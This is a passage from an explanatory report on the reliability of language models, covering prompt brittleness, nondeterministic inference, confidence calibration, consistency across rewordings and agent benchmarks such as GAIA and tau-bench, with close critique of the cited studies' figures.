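### How one token redirects a longer answer

If rewording a prompt changes an early token in the answer, the model generates the rest from a different text, even if the change only swapped two synonyms that were almost equally likely. Long answers contain many such near ties. If every token independently had a 0.1% chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer would stay identical only 37% of the time.

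A model can write out different reasoning and still reach the same answer, for example by solving an equation in a different order. But if it drops a minus sign in one version, the later steps build on the mistake. Written reasoning therefore gives a model more chances both to make mistakes and to recover from them, which may be why it reduced the effect of wording so little in Brittlebench.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

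Rounding makes the output of hosted models vary from run to run, even with greedy decoding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 would round to 1,230, and adding another 4 would still give 1,230. If it added the two 4s first, 1,230 + 8 would round to 1,240.

Thinking Machines showed that the order of additions varies mainly with the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The software divides long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how busy the service is. Many people had assumed that the order varies because a graphics chip runs many calculations at once and combines the results as they finish. But when the team repeated the same matrix multiplication on such a chip, the results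 were identical every time.

To see how much this matters, the team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, but from then on the model was continuing different texts.

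The team then rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. In a test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and describes a similar fix in SGLang, a program for running models.

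Hardware can also change the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the system configuration, such as the type or number of chips, could change the length of a greedy reply by up to 9,000 tokens. It recommends storing numbers with higher precision. The effect can also change test scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied by double-digit percentages between runs.

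Eliminating this variation doesn't cure brittleness, because a prompt with a typo is still a different prompt.

### A bound on the effect of rewording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why equivalent prompts get different answers. Let h₀ and h₁ be a model's vectors for two wordings at some layer, and let y be a possible next token, such as the letter of the correct option. The gradient g shows how fast the log probability of y changes as each number in h₀ changes. If the two vectors are close enough for the function between them to be nearly a straight line, then

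log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the products added. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the result can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. To first order, therefore,

|change in log P(y)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. If a model gave two wordings nearly the same vector, the right-hand side would be close to 0 and the wordings would have to get nearly the same probabilities.

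Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, which leaves room for different answers. They tested 11 small models with 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the vectors for equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in later ones. The gradient shrank across those layers, but not by enough to stop the bound from rising. An image classifier that they trained for comparison moved the vectors for images of the same class closer together through many of its layers.

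Two other results fit this account. Within each model family, a higher average bound went with a higher PromptSensiScore. Typos usually moved the vectors further than changes to spacing and punctuation did, while paraphrases of one to three words moved them least. In Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5 was likewise less affected by paraphrases than by damaged words.

### How much the bound explains

The change can be small even when the bound is large. Suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and a rewording moves the vector by (4, −3), a distance of 5. The bound is 2.5, but the first-order change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, because the vector moved in a direction that doesn't affect this token. A model could well represent two wordings differently along such directions, for instance to match the user's style, and still give the same answer.

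Over long distances, the actual change can also exceed the bound, because the straight-line approximation fails. In the two-answer example with a lead of 3, the log probability of the top answer changes at a rate of only 0.047 per unit of lead. If the lead falls by 6, the approximation predicts that the log probability will fall by 0.28, but it actually falls by 3, as the probability drops from 95% to 5%. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

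The distance of 70 is also hard to interpret because doubling every number in both vectors would double the distance between them without changing their directions. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring, but used the language models' vectors at full length. Some of the contrast between the two kinds of network may therefore come from the language models' vectors getting longer from layer to layer.

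They also tried to show that distance causes the sensitivity. Partway through the computation for one wording, they replaced its vector with the one from the other wording. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the model, and to 0.73 at three quarters. But the replacement gives the two computations the same vector and leaves fewer layers in which they can diverge again, so the difference is almost bound to shrink, and the result would look much the same in a model where distance was a poor guide to sensitivity.

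In another analysis, Liu and Chu estimated how much of the variation in the next token's logit came from the template and how much from the question. The template contributed more in nine of the 11 models. This doesn't show that the template matters more to the answer than the question does, because logits can move without changing the answer. If A and B have logits of 12 and 10 under one template, and 7 and 5 under another, both have fallen by 5 and A still leads by 2. Several of the templates also never ask for a letter, so a model may reasonably begin its reply with another word, which lowers the logits of all the letters. When people marked whole answers in *Flaw or Artifact?*, templates accounted for less than a third of the variance.

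None of the 11 models had more than 4 billion parameters, and some were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The bound is useful for describing how a rewording could affect an answer, but it doesn't yet predict which answers will change, or how often they will change in a large current model.

### Averaging over wordings

If different wordings shift the logits in different directions, averaging the logits across wordings cancels part of the shift. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared this method with several other remedies on 52 tasks, using eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They changed only the layout of the prompts and measured the spread in accuracy across ten layouts.

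Averaging the probabilities over several layouts reduced the spread significantly in four of the eight models, but it also lowered accuracy, because one bad layout could distort the average. A majority vote is less sensitive to a single bad layout, and it needs only the answers, so it works with commercial models that don't provide probabilities. On ten of the tasks, voting reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3, with almost no effect on accuracy. But the model has to run once for every layout.

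### Removing option preferences

Another remedy estimates the hidden lead and subtracts it. Researchers also call this calibration, though it corrects the choice of answer rather than the stated confidence. One version, batch calibration, averages each possible answer's log probability over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average from the answer's score on each question. If "yes" leads "no" by 0.8 on average, the answer to a question where "yes" leads by only 0.5 changes to "no".

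Of the remedies that Seleznyov and colleagues tested, batch calibration worked best on ordinary data. It reduced the spread significantly in six of the eight models, raised accuracy in all eight and took almost no extra computing. But it assumes that the possible answers are correct about equally often. If "yes" is right nine times in ten, its average lead is real information, and subtracting that lead makes the predictions worse. On test sets built so that one answer was correct for 90% of the questions, batch calibration's performance fell more than any other method's. The method also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with commercial services that return only text. *GYROval* concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for those services.

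Ok and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. PriDe, a correction method, estimates a model's letter preferences from a small sample of questions and removes them from the rest. The alternative asks each question in a given order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. The table shows the average effects on questions with at least three options:

| Remedy | Answers that change with option order | Range of accuracy across positions of the correct option | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions always answered wrongly |
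|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 16.7 points | | |
| PriDe | Almost as many | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and reverse combined | About a third fewer | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Both | About a third fewer | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe made accuracy depend much less on where the correct option was, but almost as many answers changed as before. It subtracts the same average preference from every question, so any preference that varies between questions remains.

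Reversing the order of the options moves the one at A to D. If an option gains 0.6 in log probability at A and loses 0.6 at D, the two effects cancel when its probabilities under the two orders are multiplied, because multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms. A preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains, since A swaps with D and B with C. Combining the two orders made answers more stable, but often because the models settled on a wrong option. The share of questions they always got wrong rose by more than accuracy did.

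### Training on varied prompts

Averaging has to be repeated for every question, so a model that was already stable would need less computation. Attempts to train such a model have had mixed results. When Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned their eight models on varied layouts, accuracy rose considerably, but the spread fell significantly in only one model.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, had more success with larger changes of wording. They trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 data sets, most of them with several templates, and tested them on 11 data sets from other kinds of task. They scored replies from 0 to 1 by how closely they overlapped with the expected text. For Llama 3.2 1B, the score under the worst template was 0.21 after training with one template per data set and 0.36 after training with many. The smaller models did best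 when each training batch used a single template. When a batch mixed all the templates for an example, the templates pulled 57% to 64% of the parameters in conflicting directions.

Even so, the gap between the best and worst templates remained as high as 40% to 57% of performance. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because templates for the same data set could require differently worded answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, several methods that used many templates lowered the score on the worst template.

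Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested two methods that add a penalty during training. One penalises a model for producing different output probabilities for equivalent prompts, and the other penalises it for representing those prompts differently inside the network. Both usually did no better than varied training data alone, because the improvement mostly didn't carry over to new tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues had already found that a penalty of the first kind did worse than simply training on varied layouts.

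Direct repairs to a model's internals have achieved even less. Han and colleagues tried adding a correction to the vectors and retraining a few selected layers. The best of these repairs recovered 12% of the flipped problems in Llama 3 8B, 7% in Qwen2.5 7B and 5% in Mistral 7B.

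## How calibration and brittleness depend on each other

The four imaginary systems show that a model can be calibrated but brittle, or stable but badly overconfident. This is possible because calibration depends on averages over many questions, while brittleness appears in the answers to a single question. But a model that gives contradictory answers must be wrong some of the time, so frequent contradictions limit how confident a calibrated model can be.

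### A limit on accuracy that needs no answer key

Suppose a tester asks every question in two equivalent wordings, and the model gives contradictory answers on a share q of the questions. If each question has only one correct answer, at most one answer in each contradictory pair is right. At least q/2 of all the answers are then wrong, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − q/2

overconfidence ≥ mean confidence − (1 − q/2)

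With q = 0.2 and a mean confidence of 0.95, accuracy is at most 0.90 and overconfidence is at least 0.05. The tester can calculate these limits without knowing which answers are right. In the overconfident, brittle imaginary system, 30 questions in 100 flip and mean confidence is 97%, so overconfidence must be at least 12 points. The actual figure is 17 points because the system also gets some questions wrong under both wordings.

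The same inequality limits how brittle a calibrated model can be. Its mean confidence equals its accuracy, so q can be at most 2 × (1 − mean confidence). At a mean confidence of 95%, its answers can conflict on at most 10% of questions, and at 60%, on at most 80%. A perfectly stable model can still be miscalibrated to any degree, since it can give the same wrong answer to every wording with 100% confidence.

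This elementary reasoning holds only under its assumptions. Some questions have several right answers, and a strict matching rule can mistake two phrasings of one answer for a contradiction. The wordings of a question must also be equivalent, which is hard to guarantee. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write paraphrases and filtered them with two automatic checks. People who judged about 1,250 of the pairs agreed with the filters 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the data set. If 8% of the pairs in the example above were faulty and all of them produced contradictions, q would fall from 0.20 to 0.12, and the guaranteed overconfidence from 0.05 to 0.01. However, the tester doesn't need to separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation, because the cause of a contradiction doesn't matter.

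In practice this limit on accuracy is often loose. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions received at least two different answers across six wordings. Five of the six answers could still be right each time, so accuracy could be as high as 97.5% at the lower rate and 95% at the higher one. Conflicting marks can also come from a model answering a question only some of the time, which isn't a contradiction. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Faghih and colleagues marked answers as right, wrong or not attempted, and Qwen3 1.7B got conflicting marks on 47% of the questions. It answered only about 1% correctly, so nearly all of these conflicts were between "wrong" and "not attempted".

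### Whether doubtful answers flip more often

When Ok and colleagues reordered the options of multiple-choice questions, answers with a narrow lead changed more often. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in French questions after leaving out apostrophes, removing accents or adding typos. Six open models answered each question in its original form, with a few edits, and with more edits. The edits altered at most about 10% of the words on average. The researchers sorted the originally right answers into four equal groups by the gap in probability between the top two options. If the gap were irrelevant, each group would contain about 25% of the flips from right to wrong. The group with the smallest gaps contained 63% to 97% of them, depending on the model and the number of edits.

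For Qwen3 32B, the heavier edits turned 79 of about 2,710 correct answers wrong, and 74 of these came from the group with the smallest gaps. The edits changed about 11% of the correct answers in that group, compared with about 0.25% of the others.

Confidence doesn't have to be well calibrated to predict flips. Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.16 on the original questions, four times that of Qwen3 32B, yet 87% of its flips under the heavier edits came from the group with the smallest gaps. Its confidences were too high, but the fragile answers still ranked near the bottom. Confidence predicted flips least well in Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate of the six models, where 65 of 178 flips affected answers with larger gaps.

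Two other experiments had similar results. Zhuo and colleagues found that three small models were less confident on questions whose answers varied more across 12 prompt templates. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, reworded mathematics problems in seven ways and compared how much a model's answers varied with the share of other models that got the problem wrong. The rank correlations were 0.56 and 0.53 on two sets of problems. They were still 0.55 and 0.42 among problems that the model had answered correctly in the original wording, so if rewording a problem changes a model's correct answer, the problem is often hard.

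In one example, Qwen3 8B correctly chose option E for a problem about a complex number. Across the seven rewordings, it chose E twice, chose A three times, and gave no readable answer twice. Three-quarters of the reference models got the original problem wrong.

### Confident answers that still flip

Rewording a question can flip a model's answer even when the model gave that answer a high probability. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, asked GPT-3 whether Jay-Z would reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Jay-Z is the older of the two rappers, but GPT-3 answered "No" with a probability of 92%. It answered "No" with 97% when the question began "Will Jay-Z hit the age of 60", but "Yes" with 94% when the question began "Before Kendrick Lamar".

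The last two answers can't both be right, so their chances of being right can't add up to more than 100%, but their probabilities, read as confidences, add up to 191%. If "Yes" and "No" were the only possible answers, going from 92% for "No" to 94% for "Yes" would take a shift of about 5.2 in the difference between their logits, compared with only 0.3 in the earlier logit-lead example. You can't tell from the probability under one wording how large the shift under another will be.

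Asking the original question again wouldn't have exposed the problem, since GPT-3 would have said "No" about nine times in ten. Correcting the confidences with a fitted curve wouldn't have helped much either, because it would lower the confidence of every answer given at 92% by the same amount, including answers that stay the same however the question is worded.

### Whether confidence holds steady

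An answer can also stay the same while the confidence attached to it changes. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They proposed three tests:

- Robustness requires confidence to stay the same when the prompt is worded differently but the answer means the same.
- Stability requires equivalent answers to the same prompt, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", to get the same confidence.
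- Sensitivity requires confidence to change when the meaning of the answer changes.

The scores for robustness and stability are 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidences that should match. For sensitivity, the researchers drew ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. The score is the average over questions of

|D(most common, rarest) − D(most common, most common)|

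where D is the mean difference in confidence, ignoring its sign, between answers from the two groups named. None of the three tests needs an answer key. Five of the methods had these averages on PopQA, one of the question sets:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
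| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SAPLMA | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

P(IK) and SAPLMA are small classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors. P(IK) uses the vector at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so it gives every answer to that question the same confidence. It had the lowest ECE of the five methods but no sensitivity to changes in the answer. Stated confidence was steady mainly because it was unresponsive. It barely changed even when the meaning of the answer did, and it was off by 61 points on average.

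A method can pass a calibration test and fail on sensitivity because calibration depends on averages over many answers. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose chance of being answered correctly was spread evenly between 0 and 1. A method that reported a question's chance as its confidence in every answer to that question had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of 0. This matters most for a brittle model. If the model answers "Paris" to one wording and "Lyon" to another, such a method might give both answers 50% confidence. Those scores can be perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone choose between the two answers.

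The sensitivity score also has weaknesses. It ignores which answer gets more confidence, so a method can score well even if it favors the wrong one. Two answers with different meanings can also both be wrong, in which case both should get a confidence near 0. In the simulation, a method that reported 0 or 1 at random scored 0.18, about as much as token probability did on PopQA. Only its low stability, 0.72, revealed the randomness.

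The high robustness scores also come from an easy test. Xia and colleagues changed only the instructions, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and compared confidences only where the answers were equivalent. The scores don't cover reworded questions or cases where the answer changed. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) paraphrased the sentences that the questions were about. In every model but one, the probabilities given to the answer options had an average correlation below 0.2 across paraphrases.

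Yu and colleagues found smaller but uneven changes. Temperature scaling fitted on clean French text also worked on the altered text, lowering Gemma 3 27B's ECE from 0.166 to 0.031 under the heavier edits. But overall ECE could hide changes among less confident answers. Qwen3 14B's overall ECE hardly changed, but among answers it gave with 40% to 50% confidence, accuracy fell from 51% on the original questions to 34% after the heavier edits, while average confidence stayed at about 46%. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their probabilities weren't always more stable. Under the heavier edits, Qwen3 32B lost only half as much accuracy as Qwen3 14B, yet its log loss rose more.

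### Agreement across wordings as a confidence

If confident answers can flip, a tester can reword the question and use the share of matching answers as the confidence. Gao and colleagues built their method, SPUQ, on this idea. In one version,

confidence = Σᵢ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

where y₀ is the answer to the original question and yᵢ the answer to rewording i. The function s measures how well two answers match, from 0 to 1, and the weight wᵢ is higher for rewordings closer to the original. GPT-3 answered "No" to two of the four rewordings of the Jay-Z question, so its confidence in "No" drops from 92% to about 50%. With so few wordings the scale is coarse. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses the share of five wordings that produce an answer, so its confidences can only be multiples of 20%.

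Rewording a question can reveal inconsistency that repeated sampling from a single wording misses. Suppose a model answers A with 95% probability for half the wordings of a question, and B with 95% probability for the other half. Samples from any one wording will give the same answer about 95% of the time, but across all wordings A and B will each get about half the answers.

Across five models from OpenAI and Google, SPUQ roughly halved ECE on average compared with the other methods tested, and the benefit levelled off at about five rewordings. Part of the gain came from something other than rewording, because SPUQ could also raise the temperature, which makes the answers more varied. The researchers also chose its settings to minimise ECE on 30 marked questions.

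On newer models, rewording the question seems to have only a small advantage over repeatedly sampling answers to one wording. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models. SPUQ's AUROC was competitive but lower than that of the best methods that sampled answers to a single wording. Bao and colleagues found that disagreement across rewordings tracked difficulty only slightly better than semantic entropy over repeated samples, with correlations of 0.56 versus 0.51 on one set and 0.53 versus 0.51 on the other.

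Lowering a model's confidence can make its calibration worse. Wang and Zhang found that GPT-5 mini was right about 95% of the time on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and that its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.01. Combining stated confidences over five samples raised the ECE to 0.11, probably because occasional disagreements lowered the confidence below the accuracy. Using agreement across rewordings to measure confidence could also make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

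When confidence is measured by agreement across wordings, a mistake that the model repeats under every wording looks certain. If a question has one correct answer, that answer can't appear more often than the most common answer. Average agreement on the most common answer is therefore at least as high as accuracy over the same answers, and repeated mistakes can push it far higher. The results of Faghih and colleagues suggest that such mistakes are common on hard factual questions. GPT-4.1 got the same mark under every wording on 70% of the SimpleQA questions. It answered only 38% of the original wordings correctly and declined about 11%, so it must have been wrong under every wording on at least about a fifth of the questions. Its wrong answers to a question may have differed across wordings, but wherever they matched, agreement would have been 100%.

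Faghih and colleagues also tried to improve the answers themselves by having a model paraphrase a question before answering it. On SimpleQA, this raised the share of right answers in six of seven models. But GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to answer far less often, so its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% while its right answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

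### One score for several properties

Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, combined calibration and robustness with discrimination in a Composite Reliability Score (CRS). They tested ten open models on five sets of questions and gave each model three component scores:

C = max(0, 1 − ECE / highest ECE among the models)

R = 1 − average drop in accuracy / average original accuracy

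U = (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5

The CRS is the average of the three. A score of 0.8 or more counts as high reliability, suitable for use with minimal supervision, and a score from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate, suitable for use with human oversight. The last column below recalculates the average from the published components:

| Model | C | R | U | Published CRS | Average of C, R and U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
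| Mistral 8x22B | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

MiniMax-Text-01 and Gemma 2 have almost the same total for different reasons. On these figures, MiniMax is the better choice for someone who needs accurate probabilities, and Gemma 2 for someone who has to decide which answers to check. An average also lets a strength offset a weakness that makes the system useless to its users. The perfectly calibrated code reviewer that attaches 70% to every verdict would get a C of 1 and a U of 0. If rewording never lowered its accuracy, its CRS would be 0.67. That score counts as suitable for use with human oversight, even though the overseer couldn't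 tell which verdicts to check.

The components C and R also have problems. C depends on the worst model in the comparison, so Falcon 7B scores 0 with an ECE of 0.062 but would score 0.5 if the comparison included a model with twice that ECE. R uses average accuracy, so it doesn't detect flips that cancel out. It also mixes typos and paraphrases with word substitutions chosen to make the model fail.

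The published numbers don't follow from the formulas either. The totals for the three lowest-ranked models are higher than the averages of their components, and correcting this would move Mistral 7B from moderate to low reliability. Mistral 8x22B's ECE of 0.031 is half of Falcon's, so its C should be 0.50, not the published 0.91. Salla and colleagues say the CRS uses confidences corrected after training, but the corrected ECE of 0.025 would raise C only to about 0.60.

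## Whether newer models are more reliable

Newer models are more reliable in some respects than in others. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, models' stated confidence in their work came much closer to their success rate, and they coped slightly better with reworded instructions. They improved less at telling their successes from their failures. On open-ended tasks, even a strong model often succeeded in one run and failed in the next. By late 2026 the leading models answered almost all of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, but not every time.

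### Errors on easy questions in 2024

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They compared models' errors with how hard people find the same questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reuses their test and describes its questions as covering simple arithmetic, rearranged words, geography, science and reworking information. Each question has 27 wordings, and the human data came from 189 residents of the US and the UK.

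According to Moros Daval, who worked on the 2024 study, larger size and further training had made models more accurate on average and less sensitive to wording. But the models still failed some easy questions while solving harder ones, so there was no level of difficulty below which people could trust the answers without checking them.

### Fifteen models as agents

Rabanser and colleagues ran the widest comparison across model generations, using their measures for agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest were Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

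The team tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

In the paper, the agents ran every task five times, at temperature 0 wherever the model allowed it. They also received five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. After finishing a task, the agent reviewed its work and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

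The final results differ from those of an earlier preprint because the team fixed two problems. Some agents had been able to get the GAIA answers from a file and from public websites, so the team blocked access to both. The team also changed the formula for consistency, which had given a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded in four runs out of five or in three.

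Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the experiment's dashboard, gives scores averaged over the two benchmarks. The table below splits the 15 models by accuracy. ECE is 1 minus the dashboard's calibration score, and the paraphrase ratio is accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

| Average | Six most accurate models | Other nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 42% |
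| ECE | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Consistency of outcome across runs | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Paraphrase ratio | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Calibration differs most between the groups, while discrimination and robustness to paraphrase differ little. Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar pattern over time. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and the Claude models did especially well. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

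Three models show the changes in more detail. The τ-bench figures come from the dashboard's τ-bench (airline, clean) pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The GAIA figures are estimates calculated from these pages and the averages over both benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Consistency of outcome | Paraphrase ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.671 | 0.411 | 0.761 | 1.000 |
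| GPT-5.2 (December 2025), τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.272 | 0.567 | 0.795 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026), τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.110 | 0.720 | 0.829 | 1.000 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 13% | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 63% | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

### How much calibration improved

Part of the improvement in calibration follows from higher accuracy. A model that always claims 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate. On τ-bench, the error rate was 0.397 for GPT-5.2 and 0.205 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2's ECE was 69% of its error rate. If GPT-5.5 had kept the same proportion, its ECE would have fallen to 0.14 from the drop in errors alone. It fell to 0.11, so by this estimate higher accuracy accounts for most of the change between these two models. Some of the remaining 0.11 may be due to chance, since there were only 26 tasks.

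GPT-5.5 had a Brier score of 0.156 on τ-bench. A constant forecast equal to its accuracy would have scored 0.163, so its confidences were only slightly more useful than knowing its average success rate. GPT-5.2 scored 0.305, worse than the 0.239 of a constant forecast. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 beat the constant forecast by somewhat more, scoring about 0.20 against 0.23.

Discrimination may differ between the benchmarks because their tasks differ. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the simulated customer's reactions in τ-bench give the agent a clue about whether it has succeeded. GAIA offers no such feedback, and an agent that has found a wrong figure on a web page may have no reason to doubt it. The AUROC formula printed in the paper also gives no credit for ties. If the team used that formula, models that repeat the same few confidence values would score too low.

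Faulty answer keys can also hide progress, because a model that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident when that answer is marked wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that nearly all the agents looked better calibrated on the 26 verified tasks than on the full set of 50.

### Consistency from run to run

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency remains low. Their score, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks with success rate p, counts a task the model always fails as perfectly consistent. The average can't be below (2a − 1)², where a is accuracy. On GAIA, this gives a minimum of 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku, which had 13% accuracy, but only 0.07 for GPT-5.5, which had 63%. Haiku's higher score of 0.84 therefore largely reflects how regularly it failed. The same effect may partly explain the paper's finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger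 ones.

Counting tasks gives a clearer picture. The τ-bench figures for these three models fit three complete runs of the 26 tasks and can't come from five complete runs, so the dashboard seems to use three. An accuracy of 79.5%, for example, is 62 successes in 78 attempts, but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts would give it. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 and any other task scores 1, which makes it possible to work out roughly how many tasks each model solved every time:

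| τ-bench, 26 tasks | Solved in all three runs | Solved in one or two | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

The consistency score rose only from 0.76 to 0.83 between Haiku and GPT-5.5, but the number of tasks that an airline could depend on the agent to solve rose from at most three to at least 18. Of the tasks it could solve at all, GPT-5.5 was inconsistent on about a fifth, compared with about a third for GPT-5.2 and most for Haiku. The consistency score therefore understates how much more dependable newer models are on this benchmark, though an airline would still have to deal with the five tasks that GPT-5.5 solved only some of the time.

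Newer models have made less progress on GAIA. GPT-5.5's consistency of 0.59 means that it succeeded on some runs and failed on others for at least two in five tasks, whether each task was run three times or five. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors on this benchmark.

Some of that variation comes from outside the model. GAIA agents browse the live web, where search results and pages can change between runs. The benchmark also accepts only answers that match the key almost exactly, so a correct answer can fail because of its format. But the low temperature may have made agents look steadier than they would be at the settings people use for the best accuracy.

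The agents also varied in how they worked, choosing similar kinds of action from run to run but carrying them out in different orders. A customer may not care whether an agent checks the fare before or after the passenger's details, but anyone auditing its work will find the job harder if the order keeps changing. Cost was also less predictable on GAIA, especially on hard tasks, where Claude and Gemini models took many more actions.

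### Reworded tasks and broken tools

Most of the strongest models handled the hurried paraphrases well on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the model to run a different web search, and every later step builds on the results.

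A perfect paraphrase ratio on τ-bench can be weak evidence of reliability. Claude 3 Haiku had one, but it solved only a fifth of the tasks, so it had little accuracy to lose. GPT-5.2's ratio of 0.872 means its accuracy fell from 60.3% to about 52.5%. GPT-5.5's ratio of 1 means its accuracy didn't fall, but individual tasks may still have changed between solved and failed.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the task. A sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. Errors like this can make an agent look more or less robust than it is, depending on whether the new task is easier.

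Agents coped much better with broken tools than with new wording, which Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. But the test of broken tools was mild. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. About a tenth of the faults remained after the retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so agents had to handle an error in only about 2% of calls. A near-perfect score on this test is weak evidence that agents can manage a real outage.

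### How far the results reach

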